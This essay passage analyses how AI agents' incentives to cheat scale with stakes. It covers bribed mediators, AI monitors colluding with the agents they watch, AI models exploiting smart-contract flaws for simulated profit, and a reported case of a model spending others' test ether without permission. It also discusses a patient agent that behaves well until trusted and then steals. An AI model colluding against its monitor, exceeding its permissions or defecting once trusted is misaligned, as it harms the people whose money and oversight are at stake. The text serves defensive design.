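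Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Copies told to deceive earned little or no more than their opponents. But each match had ten stages, and after each one the players could study their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. In a single large deal, a trick would have to work only once, before the opponent could adapt.

### What a mediator can sell

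Agents that don't want to reveal their code may ask a mediator to coordinate them. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* illustrates the danger with two cars at a crossing. A mediator picks a signal at random and tells each car what to do:

| Signal | Chance | Payoff to car A | Payoff to car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drives fast, B stops | 1/3 | 7 | 2 |
| B drives fast, A stops | 1/3 | 2 | 7 |
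| A drives with caution, B stops | 1/6 | 6 | 2 |
| B drives with caution, A stops | 1/6 | 2 | 6 |

If both cars obey, each earns about 4.3 on average. However, a car that has to stop while the other drives cautiously earns 2, but could earn 3 by driving fast. A deposit of slightly more than 1 would remove the incentive to drive fast.

The deposit doesn't stop a car's owner from bribing the mediator. An owner whose car always got to drive fast would earn 7 at each crossing, so he could pay a bribe of up to about 2.7. Because the signals are random, one favourable signal wouldn't prove bribery. A mediator who always favoured the same car would soon look suspicious, but one who raised the car's chance of driving fast from a third to a half might escape notice for dozens of crossings. If every payoff rose tenfold, the deposit would have to rise to more than 10, and the largest bribe worth paying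 would rise to about 27.

A mediator can also sell false assurances. Suppose two agents show their private code to a mediator, who tells each that the other is running what it promised. One owner could pay the mediator to lie, and the other owner, who never sees the code, would have no evidence of the lie. A mediator who drafts the contract may keep nearly all the benefit of the deal. On blockchains, those who decide the order of transactions profit from seeing other people's plans first.

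### How ability enters the honesty condition

Let a stand for an agent's ability. G(a) is the most it could gain by cheating, p(a) is the chance that someone discovers and proves it, and L(a) is what the agent or its owner would then lose. Honesty pays as long as

G(a) ≤ p(a) × L(a).

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and its operator would lose the contract if anyone caught the agent diverting money. The operator then replaces the agent with a more capable one, and the contract stays the same:

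| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Most it could take, G | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of discovery and proof, p | 80% | 40% |
| Loss if discovered, L | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected loss, p × L | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Does honesty pay? | Yes | No |

The new agent can take more because it has found a way into a second account. It is harder to catch because it can make a theft look like an ordinary invoice. It also does better work, so the operator would lose more future business if the theft were discovered, but this loss has grown less than the gain from stealing. The company could restore the balance by returning the chance of discovery to 80 per cent, or by doubling the loss with a $25,000 deposit.

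A more capable agent is not always more tempted to cheat. If the new agent had only become better at its job, the gain from cheating would have stayed at $2,000 while the loss rose, and the contract would have become safer. Better AI can also help the company catch cheats, because the chance of discovery depends on how capable the watcher is compared with the agent.

If the watcher is another AI agent, though, it may collude with the agent it watches. Duclaux and colleagues point out that many AI safety plans rely on agents to check each other. When each agent would gain by reporting the other, keeping quiet together is the cooperative outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, cooperation meant to represent this kind of collusion grew with transparency. Disclosing code may therefore be useful between two traders but harmful when one agent is supposed to watch the other.

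### AI agents that find flaws in contracts

The best measurements of how ability affects the gain from cheating come from smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on blockchains. Anyone can read most of these programs, and researchers can work out how much a thief could take by exploiting a flaw. In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, used simulated copies of the blockchains to test ten AI models on 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025.

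Together, the models exploited 207 of the contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million. Some may have learned about the original thefts in training, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at thefts after the models' training data ended. Models exploited more than half of these contracts, for up to $4.6 million. The best result a year earlier was 2 per cent of these contracts and about $5,000.

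Xiao and colleagues calculate that these takings doubled every 1.3 months. But two contracts account for 92 per cent of the $4.6 million, so the growth rate depends heavily on when models became able to exploit them.

The size of a theft depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and had no clear connection with how complex its code was. A contract therefore doesn't become harder to rob as people put more money into it, so the prize grows relative to the security.

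The models also searched 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. They found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, which left an average profit of $109 per flaw.

An attacker with the same costs and success rate would break even if the average flaw were worth $1,738. Over four generations of Claude models, the text a model had to process to develop a successful attack fell by about 70 per cent. If the cost of searching fell by the same proportion, the attacker would break even at about $520. Many contracts that had held too little money to be worth attacking would then become profitable targets, even though nobody had added money to them.

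Developers can also run the same search for $1.22, but someone has to act on the result. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one flawed contract, though a volunteer rescued the money in it. They found no way to contact the developers of the other, and a thief found its flaw four days after the AI did and took about $1,000.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports much weaker results than Xiao and colleagues. The best agent exploited 61 per cent of the flaws in an existing test, EVMBench, but none of the five agents could profit from any of 22 real incidents, with six hours for each. They often failed to understand how a contract depended on other programs, or gave up after several attempts. The difference may lie in the choice of contracts or in the help the agents received. Either way, success on well-known kinds of flaw poorly predicts success on a complicated new one.

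That study dates from March 2026, and there is newer evidence from other software. Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in open-source programs. Security experts had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were serious. A patch repairs a flaw, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. In November, Riley (2026) reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that AI had turned patches into attacks without human help. If AI can do this quickly, people who are slow to install patches will be in more danger.

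A later benchmark, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), uses 541 real thefts to test agents on defence as well as attack. Agents must repair some of the flawed contracts, and a repair passes only if it blocks the original theft and still lets legitimate transactions through.

### Security proofs written by AI

AI can also prove that a program is free of certain flaws. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. A computer checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

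*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) described similar work on the software behind Signal, the private messaging service. The team's AI agents proved, among other things, that the code keeps users' messages secret in ways Signal's designers intended. The proofs cover the code people actually use, in the form a processor runs.

Proofs like these could make disclosed code a much more binding commitment. A trader could check a proof that a contract never pays out more than it should, however much money it holds. Unlike a deposit, the proof would not need to grow with the amount at stake.

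But a proof covers only the properties somebody wrote down, under the conditions they assumed. Claude's proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries won't crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes when run on a simplified model of a computer. EconoTimes notes that the libraries may still contain other bugs. A program can also run without crashing and still send money to the wrong person.

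Sometimes the property being proved is worthless. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines code that AI models wrote along with proofs of its correctness, and gives the example of a condition that is true of every number. If a contract's only rule is that each payment must be "valid", and "valid" is defined to include any payment, the checker will accept a proof that the contract follows its rule.

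A proof's assumptions can be wrong too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating system. The proof takes about 1.6 million lines for a 6,657-line program. It shows that the system won't crash, but not that one program's data stays hidden from another. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor model that such proofs depend on.

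People therefore still have to check what a proof means. In the Signal project, the AI wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer can check, but the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of definitions and assumptions that the computer must take as given.

As the prize grows, attackers also have more reason to look for a way around the proof. The Beanstalk attacker bought votes and used the voting rules to take the money, and the Binance thieves probably took over the systems that sign payments. Perfect code would not have stopped either attack unless the rules had also been different. Proofs should still help defenders more than attackers where someone maintains the code and knows what it is supposed to do. They will probably help much less with old contracts that no one maintains.

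### Does the comparison with blockchains hold?

Attackers on blockchains usually want money. An AI agent instead acts on the dispositions it acquired in training, so it may keep its promises without weighing what it would gain by breaking them. In Vaid's experiments, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. If every agent were reliably honest, the amount at stake wouldn't matter.

But an agent that isn't seeking profit can still do harm. *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed seven incidents of misconduct by its models. In one, a model spent someone else's ether on a practice network to publish a smart contract. Test ether has no real value, so the model probably wasn't motivated by greed. An agent that breaks rules to finish a task may also ignore a fine or a lost deposit, in which case the honesty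 condition overstates how well penalties deter cheating.

Training also can't remove the interests of the people agents represent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that an agent shouldn't simply be generous, because a person's financial agent has no right to give away that person's money. It has to drive a hard bargain within the rules. An owner who wants to cheat may choose a less scrupulous model or give it misleading instructions. The other side usually can't verify which model it is dealing with, so it can't treat a trained disposition as a commitment.

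Another objection is that most agents will belong to companies that a court can find. If a bank's purchasing agent cheats a supplier, the supplier can sue the bank. This is a good reason to expect much ordinary commerce between agents to work as well as commerce between their owners does now.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* argues that checking identities is impractical for bots, because one operator can easily create many false identities. That is true of open networks, but a marketplace could require every agent to name a legally responsible owner, and then it wouldn't matter how many bots each owner ran. This would be harder to enforce when the owner has no assets a court could seize, is in a country that won't cooperate, or has done something that may not be illegal. The case against the Peraire-Bueno brothers shows that knowing who took the money may not be enough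 to get a conviction.

Budish's result is even narrower, because the enormous costs he calculates apply only where anonymous strangers can join freely. His analysis of Bitcoin therefore doesn't show that cooperation between AI agents must become unaffordable as stakes grow.

The argument about rare, large prizes doesn't depend on Budish's result, however, because it requires only that the gain from cheating can exceed the expected loss, which can happen between named parties too. Some markets for agents may also come close to his conditions. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so where nobody checks who owns an agent, a cheat can keep returning under new names.

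### When the stakes rise tenfold

Suppose an agent handles $10,000 at a time and could steal all of it, and the amount then grows to $100,000. Several designs could keep the money safe, but the increase affects them differently.

The owner could use ten agents and keep each one's limit at $10,000, so that no single agent could steal more than before. If each had a 1 per cent chance of stealing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would steal that year would be one in a hundred billion billion. But if all ten are copies of one model with the same weakness, the chance could be close to 1 per cent. Xiao and colleagues saw a shared weakness increase the loss in simulation. GPT-5 took $1.12 million after finding a flaw in one contract, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by using the same flaw against many other pools of money. Dividing the money therefore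 limits the loss only if different models, passwords and programs protect the parts.

A deposit can grow with the sum at risk. If a thief keeps what he steals but has an 80 per cent chance of losing his deposit, the deposit must be at least $12,500 when $10,000 is at risk and $125,000 when $100,000 is. If a more capable agent is only half as likely to be caught, the larger deposit must be $250,000. Holding that deposit would cost a bank under $2,500 a year at Budish's estimate of less than 1 per cent. A small firm that had to borrow the money at 15 per cent would pay $37,500 a year, and might leave the market. The deposit must also cover the largest sum the agent could reach, which may be more than the sum the agent is meant to handle.

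A delay before payments become final gives people time to cancel a theft. Suppose each day of delay brings an 80 per cent chance of discovering the theft, which costs $2,000 to prepare. With a one-day delay, a thief has a 20 per cent chance of keeping $10,000, so he expects to take $2,000 and only breaks even. If he steals $100,000, he expects to keep $20,000. A three-day delay cuts his chance to 0.8 per cent and his expected takings to $800. Each further tenfold rise in the stakes would require only about a day and a half more delay.

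This calculation may overstate the value of delays because it assumes that each day's check is independent. A theft hidden well enough to escape the first check may escape the rest. Delays also require someone with the power to cancel payments, and that person can abuse it or take bribes.

Gradually increasing responsibility works well against careless or unreliable agents, because they are likely to make mistakes while the sums are small. If each step can at most double the sum, going from $10,000 to $100,000 takes at least four steps. But a patient defector can behave well at every step and steal at the end. If it has to wait a year and could earn 10 per cent elsewhere, a prize of $100,000 is still worth about $91,000 to it at the start, and it collects honest fees while it waits. An operator can also replace the model after it has earned trust, so the record may belong to a different agent.

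Under operator liability, a court makes an agent's operator pay for what the agent takes. Compensation rises automatically with the loss, up to what the operator can pay. An operator with $50,000 could repay a theft of $10,000 but not one of $100,000, so operators would need more assets or insurance before their agents took on larger responsibilities. Liability can work even if the agent doesn't care about penalties, because an operator who expects to pay has reason to choose a safer model, watch it closely and limit its access to money.

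Lawmakers could also let AI agents own assets and be sued in their own name. A victim could then recover money from the agent even if its owner had disappeared. But an agent with $20,000 could pay for a theft of $10,000, not one of $100,000. Losing the money would deter the agent only if it acted to protect its wealth, and a capable agent that did so might also learn to hide its money. Owners could also use agents to avoid liability. A firm could give its agent $20,000, let it take large risks and leave victims with no claim on anyone else. Giving agents legal standing would therefore be safer if their owners remained liable too.

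| Design | What a tenfold rise in stakes requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on what one agent controls | Ten times as many agents or payments | All the agents share one weakness, or collude |
| Deposit sized to exposure | A deposit at least ten times as large | Nobody foresees the largest prize, or honest firms can't afford the deposit |
| Delay before settlement | A longer delay, perhaps by only a day or two | The theft is well hidden, or whoever can cancel payments is corrupt |
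| Gradual increase in responsibility | More steps | A defector waits, or the operator replaces the agent |
| Operator liability | An owner or insurer with enough money | The owner is poor, hidden or beyond the court's reach |
| Assets or legal standing for agents | Ten times the assets | The agent ignores losses, or its owner uses it to avoid liability |

Limits and delays are more useful when nobody is sure what motivates an agent, because they reduce how much it can take whether it is greedy, confused or under someone else's control. Deposits and liability deter cheating through the fear of loss, so they are more useful against owners who might profit from it. But an operator worth $1 million can't offer a credible penalty for stealing $100 million, even if its agent has an excellent record. Anyone entrusting the agent with that much would have to divide the sum, delay the payment or find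 a richer guarantor.
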